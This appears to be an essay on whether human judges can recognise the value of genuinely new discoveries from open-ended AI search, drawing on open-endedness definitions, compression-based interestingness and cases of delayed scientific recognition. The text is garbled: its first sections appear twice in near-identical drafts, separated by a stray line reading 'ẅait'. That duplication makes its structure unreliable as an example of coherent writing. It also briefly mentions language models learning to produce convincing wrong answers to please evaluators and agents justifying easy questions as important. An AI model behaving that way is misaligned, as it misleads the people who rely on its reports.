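# Whether People Can Recognize the Value of Genuinely New Machine Discoveries

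## What it means for people to judge machine discoveries

Open-ended search is a way of running a computer program so that it keeps producing new things without working toward a fixed goal. These things, which researchers call artifacts, may be images, robot gaits, molecules, game moves, proofs or definitions. The program varies what it already has, keeps some of the variants, and varies those in turn. Most machine learning instead uses what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search, in which an engineer writes a formula that measures success and the program adjusts itself to raise the score.

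Biological evolution is the standard model of open-ended discovery. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, treat evolution on Earth as one run of a single algorithm that produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain over billions of years. They also explain why pursuing a goal can hinder discovery. Suppose a program breeds simulated animals for walking speed, and one develops a precursor of wings. Because the precursor doesn't make the animal walk faster, the program discards it, along with everything that might have evolved from it. Researchers call an artifact like this a stepping stone because it has little visible value but makes something valuable reachable later. Novelty search, an algorithm by Lehman and Stanley, drops the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from everything it has found before. Starting from two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced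 robots that walked significantly better, on average, than those a conventional algorithm had bred for walking.

### Why the search needs a judge

A search that rewards only novelty soon runs out of interesting results. A walking simulator allows only a limited number of interesting gaits, as Stanley and colleagues admit, and after that novelty search can keep producing jittery ones almost forever. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, imagine an agent that spends its time rearranging silverware. Every arrangement is new and learnable, but none is worth learning. Researchers have written many formulas meant to measure how interesting something is, and programs have repeatedly found trivial ways to score well on them.

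Someone or something has to decide which artifacts the program keeps and builds on. The judge looks for interestingness, which is how much a specified observer thinks an artifact is worth keeping, studying or building on.

A human arbiter is a person whose judgment decides what survives. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, play this role when they breed new images from existing ones, and the archive has branched out into pictures of insects, animals and faces. An AI model that replaces people in this role is a model judge. Zhang and colleagues tried one in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull ones, such as collecting some larger number of logs, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Based on what the agent could already do, a language model picked the tasks that people would find interesting to learn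 next. The program then cut the chance of practicing any dull task to a thousandth. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practiced tasks at random or practiced whatever they were improving at.

The researchers had themselves decided which 15 tasks were interesting, so the result is evidence that a language model can reproduce human taste. It doesn't show whether such a model would notice value that people overlook, and there is some reason to doubt that it would, since it learned its taste from human writing. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents a task, finds the most similar ones in a growing archive of earlier tasks it builds on, and asks a model whether the new task is interesting by comparison.

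Much recent AI mathematics did not need this kind of judge. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions two results from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and Anthropic's model Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In both cases, people had set the goal beforehand, and everyone could agree on what would count as reaching it. When a program also chooses its own questions and definitions, people have no such goal against which to check its results.

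### Why some researchers want people in the role

One reason to have people judge machine discoveries is oversight. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that people ultimately define what is safe and desirable, and that an open-ended system will, by its nature, produce things its designers did not foresee. A person in the loop can watch the artifacts, filter which ones go into the next round, and step in when something looks dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study and publish whatever they like, and may stumble on a new weapon. The other has a central agency that controls what everyone works on, and it makes little progress. They leave open the question of where to stand between the two. A human arbiter is one possible compromise, because the program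 still explores freely and people control only what it builds on.

The other reason is relevance to human needs. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may end up pursuing obscure theorems and useless proteins. They define open-endedness relative to an observer, who must find the system's artifacts both new and possible to learn from. They prioritize human observers because the aim is to make things of value to people. They add that people can guide a system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it makes.

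Recent evidence suggests that machines' taste in research differs from that of human researchers. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI agents the research questions behind three conference papers, hid the papers' findings, and counted how many the agents reached on their own, with no score to guide them. The agents recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average, far more than rival systems, but they also put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. I would read that second finding with some care.

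ẅait

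## What it means for people to judge machine discoveries

In open-ended search, a computer program keeps producing new things without working toward a fixed goal. It varies what it already has, keeps some of the variants, and varies those in turn. Researchers call the results artifacts, which may be images, robot gaits, molecules, game moves, proofs or definitions. Most machine learning instead uses what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search, in which an engineer writes a formula that measures success and the program adjusts itself to raise its score.

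The standard model is biological evolution, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) treat in *Open-endedness* as one run of one algorithm that produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain over billions of years. They also explain how pursuing a goal can prevent discoveries. Suppose a program breeds simulated animals for walking speed and happens on a precursor of wings. The program discards it because it does not make the animal walk faster, and so loses everything that might have evolved from it. Researchers use the term "stepping stone" for an artifact like this, which has little visible worth but makes something valuable reachable later. Novelty search, an algorithm by Lehman and Stanley, drops the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from everything it has found before. Starting from two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that on average walked significantly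 better than those a conventional algorithm had bred for walking.

### Why the search needs a judge

A search needs more than difference to keep finding interesting results. Stanley and colleagues admit that a walking simulator allows only a limited number of interesting gaits. After finding those, novelty search can keep producing jittery ones almost forever. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that spends its time rearranging silverware. It can learn each new arrangement, but none is worth learning. Researchers have written many formulas to measure how interesting something is, and programs have repeatedly found trivial ways to score well on them.

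So someone or something has to decide which artifacts the program keeps and builds on. The judge looks for interestingness, which means how much a stated observer values an artifact as something to keep, study or build on.

A human arbiter is a person whose judgment decides what survives. On Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, visitors fill this role by breeding new images from existing ones, and the archive has branched out into pictures of insects, animals and faces. A model judge is an AI model that does the job in place of people. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a simplified, two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull ones, mostly collecting more of the same thing, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. A language model picked the tasks that people would find interesting to learn next, based on what the agent could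 already do. The program then cut each dull task's weight in the practice schedule to a thousandth of what it had been. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practiced tasks at random or simply practiced whatever they were improving at.

The researchers themselves had decided which 15 tasks were interesting, so the result is evidence that a language model can reproduce human taste. It does not show whether such a model would notice value that people overlook, and there is some reason to doubt that it would, since it learned its taste from human writing. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model as a judge, much as a journal uses a referee. The system invents a task, finds the most similar tasks in its growing archive of stepping stones, and asks the model whether the new task is interesting compared with them.

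Much recent AI mathematics did not need this kind of judgment. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions two results from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Anthropic's model Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In both cases, people had set the objective beforehand, and everyone could agree on what would count as reaching it. A program that also chooses its own questions and definitions has no such agreed objective.

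### Why some researchers want people in the role

One reason for people to judge machine discoveries is oversight. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that people ultimately define what is safe and desirable, and that an open-ended system will by its nature produce things its designers did not foresee. A person overseeing the system can watch what it produces, choose which artifacts go into the next round, and step in when something looks dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study and publish whatever they like, and may discover a new weapon by accident. The other has a central agency that controls what everyone works on, and its progress suffers badly. They leave open where to stand between the two. A human arbiter is one possible compromise, because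 the program still explores freely and people control only which results it builds on.

The other reason is relevance to human needs. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a system free to explore all of mathematics or all proteins may pursue obscure theorems and useless proteins. They define open-endedness relative to an observer, who must find the system's artifacts both new and possible to learn from. They give human observers priority because the aim is to make things of value to people. They add that people can guide a system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it makes.

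There is recent evidence that machine taste in research departs from human taste. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents the research questions behind three conference papers, hid the papers' findings, and counted how many of those findings the agents reached on their own, with no score to guide them. The agents recovered 62.7 percent on average, far more than rival systems, but they also put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. Because the scoring gave credit only for what the human researchers had found, the experiment cannot show whether those directions were dull or whether researchers fail to see their worth.

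### Correct, understood, worth having

People who ask whether a machine discovery is any good often treat three questions as one: whether it is correct, whether anyone understands why, and whether it is worth having.

Take an invented case. A system that searches through molecules proposes a compound against migraine, and no chemist can say how it would act. Doctors run a large trial. Depending on how the story continues, the answers come apart:

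| How the story continues | Does it work against migraine? | Does anyone know why? | Is it worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps patients whom no other drug helps | Yes | No | Yes |
| It does the same as a cheap old drug, with worse side effects | Yes | No | No |
| Biologists trace the whole mechanism, but the effect is too small for patients to notice | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| It fails in patients, but it blocks a receptor that biologists had no means of studying | No | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory |

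The trial establishes only correctness. Verification means establishing that an artifact is correct or works, and it can succeed even if no one knows why. One common form is the outcome test, which scores an artifact by its result, such as a won game, a measured effect, or a proof that a computer accepts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts this with "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. People can take part in an outcome test too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good has measured a result, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a bad cake has prejudged it.

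A discovery can be correct and still have little value. Gangloff observes that a computer could list true theorems all day and mathematicians would want almost none of them. Du and Chung give a similar example from neural network research. A complete list of the weights and computations in a circuit describes its operation accurately, but researchers value it much less than an insightful explanation of how the circuit works, because they mainly want understanding. Understanding how a treatment works matters far less to a patient with migraine, although knowing the mechanism would help doctors foresee side effects. The value of a discovery therefore depends on who is judging it and for what purpose, and an outcome test can measure that value only where somebody has already decided which outcome matters.

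### Four ways to miss value

A judge can turn down a valuable artifact for quite different reasons, and what would put the mistake right differs as well.

1. *The artifact contradicts what the judge believes.* A chemist strikes the migraine compound off the list because, according to the textbook, molecules of that shape never reach the brain. Commentators on the game of Go made this kind of mistake when they first took move 37 by the program AlphaGo for an error. The judge understands the proposal well enough and thinks it wrong. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and an expert of that time would presumably have marked down quantum mechanics. Evidence can correct this mistake, provided that someone runs the test before the artifact goes in the bin.

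2. *The artifact exceeds what the judge can understand.* Now the judge has no firm opinion to overturn and simply cannot follow. Memory can be the limit as much as intelligence: Hughes and colleagues describe a reader who works through ever harder encyclopedia articles, forgets what a derivative is, and gets stuck on the next piece of calculus. More evidence that the artifact works will not make it intelligible. The judge needs an explanation, or has to trust an outcome test and do without one.

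3. *The judge has no time to look.* AI agents already generate ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, and Gangloff concludes that selection becomes the bottleneck. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing items into bins, by the count of Sheth and colleagues. A person who gave each iteration one minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years. FunSearch could score its candidates automatically. Where no such score exists, most artifacts go unseen, including some that the judge would have recognized at a glance.

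4. *The worth depends on later uses that do not yet exist.* Trees made giraffes possible, in an example from Stanley and colleagues, but nobody inspecting the first tree could have credited it with giraffes. They also note that gears on a bicycle are an innovation only in a world with hills, and only for riders who want to climb them. Within AI itself, Ecoffet and colleagues recall that researchers for many years did not see the potential of deep neural networks. A cleverer judge with unlimited time might guess better, but the facts that would settle the matter lie in the future. What helps is to keep the artifact anyway. Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics could hold on to new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

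One artifact can face several of these obstacles at once. A long proof that starts from an unfamiliar definition may be hard to follow, slow to read, and useless until later work builds on it.

### The opposite error

A judge can also see value where there is none. Sheth and colleagues worry that new but uninformative or misleading artifacts waste effort and give a false impression of progress. Such artifacts become harder to catch as they grow more complex. A language model rewarded for pleasing evaluators can also learn to produce convincing answers that are wrong. Agents can also take up easy questions and then justify them as important, a risk that Du and Chung liken to looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

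An arbiter can reject valuable artifacts or keep worthless ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 10,000 artifacts a day, that ten of them are valuable, and that the arbiter judges 95 percent of each kind correctly. The arbiter would keep nine or ten valuable artifacts and about 500 worthless ones. A stricter standard would remove many of the worthless artifacts but lose more of the valuable ones, while a looser standard would let through so many worthless artifacts that the valuable ones would be hard to find.

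The errors also differ in how easily people can detect them. People who build on a worthless artifact will probably notice eventually that it has no value. If the arbiter discards a valuable artifact, however, nobody will learn of the mistake unless someone rescues the artifact or discovers it again. The known cases of missed value therefore include only artifacts that were later recovered, and nobody can tell how many others there are.

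### The worry about a ceiling

Some researchers think that people's failure to recognize valuable discoveries limits what machines can achieve. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026), wants AI systems "to discover new things that humans don't know." Silver and Sutton argue that human prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on an agent, because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the human rater underrates. In open-ended search, the worry is that a human judge will discard exactly those artifacts that go beyond human understanding. The program could then never build on them, and the search would stall just as it was about to become superhuman.

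## When something is too new for an observer to learn from

Before asking whether people would throw away discoveries that exceed their understanding, we need to know what "exceed" means. Hughes and colleagues give the most exact account, expressing "new" and "possible to learn from" as two inequalities.

### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts. An observer looks at them in order and keeps a predictive model, which can be any method of guessing later artifacts from earlier ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the observer's guess about artifact number T is after seeing the first t artifacts. Because the system may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is roughly the average loss over many identical copies of the system.

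The system is novel to the observer if:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer would find even less predictable. Easier artifacts may appear in between.

The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

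A system is learnable for an observer if seeing more of its artifacts makes the observer better at predicting any given later one. The system is open-ended for that observer when it is both novel and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research lab that publishes papers and a student at another lab who reads them. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and today's particle physics harder still. Yet each paper prepares the student for the next, which is partly why papers cite earlier work.

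Suppose an expert and a beginner both follow such a lab through its first four papers, with these invented losses:

| Papers read so far | Expert, paper 2 | Expert, paper 3 | Expert, paper 4 | Beginner, paper 2 | Beginner, paper 3 | Beginner, paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 5 | – | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | – | – | 3 | – | – | 9 |

Across each row, where a reader's knowledge is fixed, the losses rise from left to right for both readers, so the lab is novel to both, as far as four papers can show. In the column for paper 4, the expert's loss falls from 6 to 5 to 3 with more reading, while the beginner's stays at 9, so the beginner has learned nothing about the fourth paper from the other three. The lab is learnable for the expert but not for the beginner, and no one could tell from the papers alone which verdict is right.

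The learnability condition is so strict that a single paper that taught the student nothing would disqualify the whole lab. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version, in which the loss may fail to fall with some small probability. Even under that version, the system fails if the student reads fifty papers without understanding them and then suddenly understands everything. This is awkward for anyone interested in discoveries that people grasp only after a long delay.

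The definition also has a version based on compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using what it has learned from earlier artifacts. Novelty then means that later artifacts require increasingly long strings if the observer's knowledge stays fixed, and learnability means that a longer history makes the strings shorter. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

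### Static, ciphers and strong players

A television showing random static is the standard hard case, because every screenful is different but none is worth watching. The viewer soon learns that each dot is random, and there is nothing else to learn. After that, no screenful is harder to predict than any other, so the static does not meet the novelty condition. If someone instead keeps switching the television to a random channel, every switch surprises the viewer. But the earlier channels give no clue to the next one, so the switching television does not meet the learnability condition. It seems right that neither television counts as open-ended.

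Encrypted text is a more troubling case. According to classical information theory, intercepted enemy messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, even if the interceptor has no key and can make no use of them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to show a gap in the classical theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. To an observer with realistic limits on computing time, almost every bit of the output is unpredictable and there is almost no pattern to learn, although anyone who has the seed can reproduce the whole string with a short program.

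Good encryption looks like static to an outsider, who would judge that neither is open-ended, though a recipient with the key may find the messages full of surprises and lessons. Sheth and colleagues, who adopt this definition of open-endedness, note that it makes novelty depend on the observer and excludes systems whose artifacts are unintelligible, such as television noise. But it would also exclude a correct theory in a mathematics that nobody can read, because a reader's loss would be equally flat in both cases. An observer who fails to learn has found a limit of their own, but cannot tell from the failure alone whether there was anything to learn.

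The opposite limit exists too. Hughes and colleagues picture a system that designs aircraft in front of three observers. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands everything and finds nothing new. (Strictly, the mouse might fail on novelty as well. If every aircraft is as baffling to it as every other, no later design can be more baffling still.)

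The other example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Its play starts to surprise an average Go player earlier in training than it surprises an expert. At some point it also stops being learnable for the average player, who cannot work out how to improve by studying such unusual moves. An oracle who already knows the perfect strategy never finds the program novel. This example uses a slightly different measure from the definition, which concerns predicting artifacts rather than improving one's own play. Someone could learn to predict AlphaZero's usual openings and still lose every game. Experiments would be needed to measure how much real players have improved.

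Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on how long it is observed. The forgetful encyclopedia reader's loss falls at first, but once memory is full, a longer history no longer helps and learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues therefore give every observer a time horizon, and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to that horizon. They apply this to AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its horizon is about a month, because it kept acquiring surprising new abilities for that long before the novelty began to level off. They add that an AI with a better memory than people might still judge itself open-ended well after people no longer do.

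### A consequence of the definition, not a finding about people

In an appendix on the subtleties of their definition, Hughes and colleagues conclude from the Go example that people will find a superhuman intelligence interesting only to the extent that they can come to understand it. This is closer to a restatement of the definition than to a prediction about how people will behave.

The paper interprets interestingness as learnability, and something is learnable for a person only if seeing more of it lowers that person's loss. Suppose a superhuman system produces artifacts so far beyond people that seeing more of them leaves people's losses flat, like the beginner's 9, 9, 9. Then the artifacts are not learnable for those people and so, in this sense, not interesting to them. The derivation uses no observations of actual people, and the appendix introduces the conclusion with the words "We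 posit."

To test this as a claim about people, a researcher would have to measure interest and learning separately. One could show volunteers a series of machine-made designs, record whether they get better at predicting the next one, and then ask how much they would give up to see more. If volunteers whose predictions had not improved still wanted to see more, the claim would be false of people, though this would not affect the definition. The result is not obvious, since many people enjoy reading about black holes without getting better at the physics.

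We need evidence to tell where the limit lies for a given group of people and whether teaching can move it. Hughes and colleagues write that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. A person's limit therefore depends partly on the explanations available. A mathematician who can't follow a proof in its raw form may be able to learn it with a good introduction.

### The trouble with cures

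The main objection is that people value many things they learn nothing from. A migraine compound that works for reasons no chemist can explain is still worth having, even if it doesn't lower any observer's loss.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which often forecast more accurately than traditional simulations without explicitly representing how fluids move. Farmers can use the better forecasts even though meteorologists learn no new law from them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes a similar point about chess engines, whose moves people trust because the engines win, even though grandmasters cannot always explain the moves. The essay raises the concern that science could keep its power to predict and control the world but stop making it intelligible. That would be a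 real loss, but the prediction and control would still be valuable.

An observer can also learn from something worthless, as with the agent that rearranges silverware. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection to the definition by Hughes and colleagues, arguing that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that the long-standing definition in creativity research requires a product to be novel and valuable, whereas Hughes and colleagues require learnability instead of value. The older definition is no more objective, since Soros and colleagues point out that judgments of value also vary with the judge and the context, but it does address value explicitly.

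Hughes and colleagues reply that the observer's choice of loss function represents interestingness, because the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer finds useful to learn about. The student who reads the lab's papers ignores the font and studies the method. Similarly, a patient could ignore molecular structure and try to predict only how many headaches they will still have on each compound. By that measure, the patient might learn a lot from a series of drug trials without learning any chemistry.

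This partly helps by explaining how a patient and a chemist can disagree about whether the same compound is interesting without either being mistaken. But the result depends heavily on what the observer chooses to predict. An average Go player who tries to predict AlphaZero's moves can't learn to do it, so learnability fails. If the player tries to predict only who will win their next game against AlphaZero, novelty fails instead, because the answer is soon the same every time.

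However, the reply does not successfully defend learnability as a measure of worth, because a loss measures error, and a result can be either better or worse than predicted. Suppose the patient expects the next compound to leave eight headache days a month. One compound leaves one day and another leaves fifteen. Each prediction is off by seven, so the usual way of measuring error gives both compounds the same score. The patient cannot fix this by choosing a loss that is low whenever the result is welcome. Hughes and colleagues require the loss to treat artifacts and predictions the same way, and the observer must choose it in advance, without any knowledge of the system. They have a good reason for this rule, because without it an observer could ignore what the system made, invent other artifacts, and call the system open-ended because of them. But the rule also leaves out any feature that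 people come to care about only because a discovery led them to notice it.

Another mismatch is that learnability is a property of a sequence of artifacts, whereas a cure can be a single artifact with no successors. Hughes and colleagues are most fairly read as defining which systems a given observer can keep learning from. That definition is sensible and matters to an arbiter who has to decide what to build on next, but it doesn't imply that a discovery nobody can understand is worthless to people.

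Zhu and Van Roy propose including usefulness in the definition of open-endedness. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that reaches that level. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the time so far, keeps growing in proportion to time.

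An agent can learn an infinite amount from an environment that is not open-ended. In one example, an agent chooses among eight slot machines, each of which always pays its own fixed amount, a number with infinitely many decimals. A single pull reveals the exact number, which is technically an infinite amount of information. But the agent never needs more than three bits to pick one machine out of eight, so the environment is not open-ended. In a contrasting example, the agent faces an endless row of switches. Turning one on lowers the reward by one point on average, but about one switch in six raises it. An agent that keeps testing switches further along the row will always find more that are worth turning on, so it always has more to learn that can increase its reward.

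This solves the silverware problem, but the definition so far covers only bandits. It requires somebody to supply the reward, and people don't have one when a program invents its own questions and definitions. The bit-equivalent also doesn't measure worth. A cure that took very little information to find would have a low bit-equivalent however many people it helped.

### Interest as progress in compression

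An older account sets the value of cures aside from the start. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, begins with an observer who tries to store everything observed so far in as few bits as possible. Any regularity helps. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short formula that makes a great many observations of falling apples cheaper to record. Data are subjectively beautiful, in his terms, when the observer can describe them briefly. They are interesting while that description is getting shorter:

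I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer's state at time t, B is beauty, and I is interestingness. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows, or the steepness of the learning curve.

If the losses in the earlier table are in bits, the second paper reduces the expert's loss on paper 4 by one bit and the third reduces it by two, so the expert's interest is rising. The beginner's loss doesn't fall, so the beginner is bored. A completely dark room and a screen of white noise are boring for the same reason, because the observer can't compress either any further. Hughes and colleagues give a yes-or-no verdict on a whole sequence, while Schmidhuber gives a quantity that changes from moment to moment and drops to zero once the observer has absorbed the pattern.

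He separates this kind of interest from outside rewards. A hot bath on a cold day is pleasant, and a song may remind someone of a first kiss, but neither pleasure is what he means by beauty. The cure is also an outside reward. He argues that agents should still be designed to be curious, because better explanations of the past generally help with later tasks. On this view, learning is a fairly reliable way to reach valuable things, but it is not the same as value.

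Measuring progress after the fact is of limited use to a judge, who has to decide which artifacts deserve attention before spending the effort to learn from them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider three broad assumptions about what sort of data the world contains. Under two of them, past progress does predict future progress, and the most important factor is how recent the last breakthrough was. The chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially as the time without progress, measured on their theoretical scale, grows. Under the third assumption, which penalizes data that take long to compute, they expect almost no further progress.

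The theory involves running times that no physical computer could reach, so the researchers also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, more than two billion programs in total. The pattern largely held, with recent progress predicting more progress and long stagnation predicting little.

This is sensible advice for a judge with limited time, but a judge who follows it will drop objects that would yield a breakthrough after long stagnation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber stress that such objects are rare but do exist. They also suspect that structured fields behave differently from their random programs, and that a long, steady history of discovery in a field may be a better sign than the date of the latest discovery. They note that what helps a person learn need not help a machine, since the two start from different knowledge and learn in different ways.

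### What limited observers can and cannot see

Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree, if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every pattern a computer could generate and favors the simple ones. But no computer can carry out that method exactly, and people are much further from it than computers are, so agreement among ideal observers is little evidence of what a human referee will notice.

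Finzi and colleagues consider all the programs that an observer with limited computing power could run in the time available, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. That description consists of the program and the bits needed to specify what it fails to predict. The program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer.

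Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 bits. The best program one observer has time to run is 200 bits long and leaves 500 bits unexplained. An observer with more time can run a 250-bit program that leaves only 100 bits of the same data unexplained. Most of what the first observer took for noise was structure that a program 50 bits longer could capture.

Limited computing power can also lead an observer to learn more. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off, and small shapes emerge that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply run the rules. One with less has to learn how the shapes behave, and so ends up with a richer model than the rules themselves. In AlphaZero's case, the rules of Go and the training procedure are also short, so classical theory implies that the trained program contains hardly any information, although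 it is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for limited observers. By the same reasoning, a machine could produce something new to people even if it followed in principle from rules they had written.

In their experiments the observers were neural networks, and nobody has a comparable measurement for a human expert. The approach may still help when a person's own loss stays flat. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can share with one another but cannot explain to people. The main difficulty would then be recognizing that a significant discovery had occurred, and they suggest that measuring compression might help. A physicist who could not read a machine's theory might still check whether it shortened the description of known experimental results. If it did, the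 theory would be more than noise. This would not show that the theory was useful, since Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is relevant to any particular task.

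## Correct scientific ideas that were first rejected

Hughes and colleagues define the point at which an observer stops learning, but only evidence can show how experts behave when a correct idea conflicts with what they know. The history of science provides many examples of scientists ignoring or rejecting ideas that their successors later taught, a pattern scholars call delayed recognition. The reasons for these rejections matter more here than their number, because a judge who dismisses an idea out of prejudice needs a different remedy from one who cannot understand it.

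### Why scientists resist discoveries

In the subtitle of *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had examined religious and ideological opposition to science more closely than opposition from scientists themselves. In a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) counted 173 later citations of the paper.

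Some of the causes on Barber's list are scientists' existing beliefs, such as theories, religious convictions and views about proper method. Lord Kelvin, for example, resisted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he could not make a mechanical model of it. Other causes are social. Eminent scientists discount unknown authors, specialists discount outsiders, and older researchers discount younger ones. In one of Barber's examples, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper he had submitted to the British Association. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Since the text had not changed, its difficulty cannot explain the rejection. Almost none of the causes on Barber's list involve ideas being too hard to understand. The closest is some biologists' distaste for mathematics.

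### Premature discoveries

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent offered a different explanation in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Experts may know of such a discovery and even think it important, but they cannot build much on it.

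His main example was a discovery whose importance he had missed himself. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues were studying the bacterium that causes pneumonia. The normal strain makes a protective capsule, and a mutant strain has lost the ability to make one. When the researchers added an extract of normal bacteria to the mutants, some of them regained the ability. The researchers purified the active substance and identified it as DNA, which implied that genes are made of DNA. Six years later, 20 essayists surveyed the first half-century of genetics for a jubilee symposium. Only one gave Avery's result more than a passing reference, and he doubted that the DNA was pure.

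Stent blames chemists' belief at the time that DNA was a chain repeating the same four units in the same order, as starch repeats one sugar. A molecule that never varies cannot carry different instructions, and proteins, which vary enormously, seemed much better suited to carrying them. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the four units occur in unequal proportions, which differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80 percent of the viral protein stays outside, and within months opinion shifted in favor of DNA.

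The evidence favors Stent's interpretation. Up to a fifth of the protein could have entered the cell in the 1952 experiment, which made it weaker evidence than Avery's purified extract, yet it persuaded people whom Avery had not. What chemists knew about the subject had changed in the meantime.

Stent's notion of prematurity still has several difficulties. He raises one himself, that "premature" might just mean "unappreciated". His criterion avoids this circularity because one can check whether an idea connects to accepted knowledge without knowing how people received it. He also considers the theory that Avery's work went unappreciated because Avery was too modest to promote it. He replies that publicity can't have been the main problem, since geneticists discussed the result widely for eight years.

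Stent probably overstates how little anyone could do with Avery's discovery. Chargaff turned his laboratory to nucleic acids because of Avery's paper, and Lederberg began looking for genetic exchange in bacteria after reading it. A discovery that is premature for most geneticists may still be usable by a biochemist.

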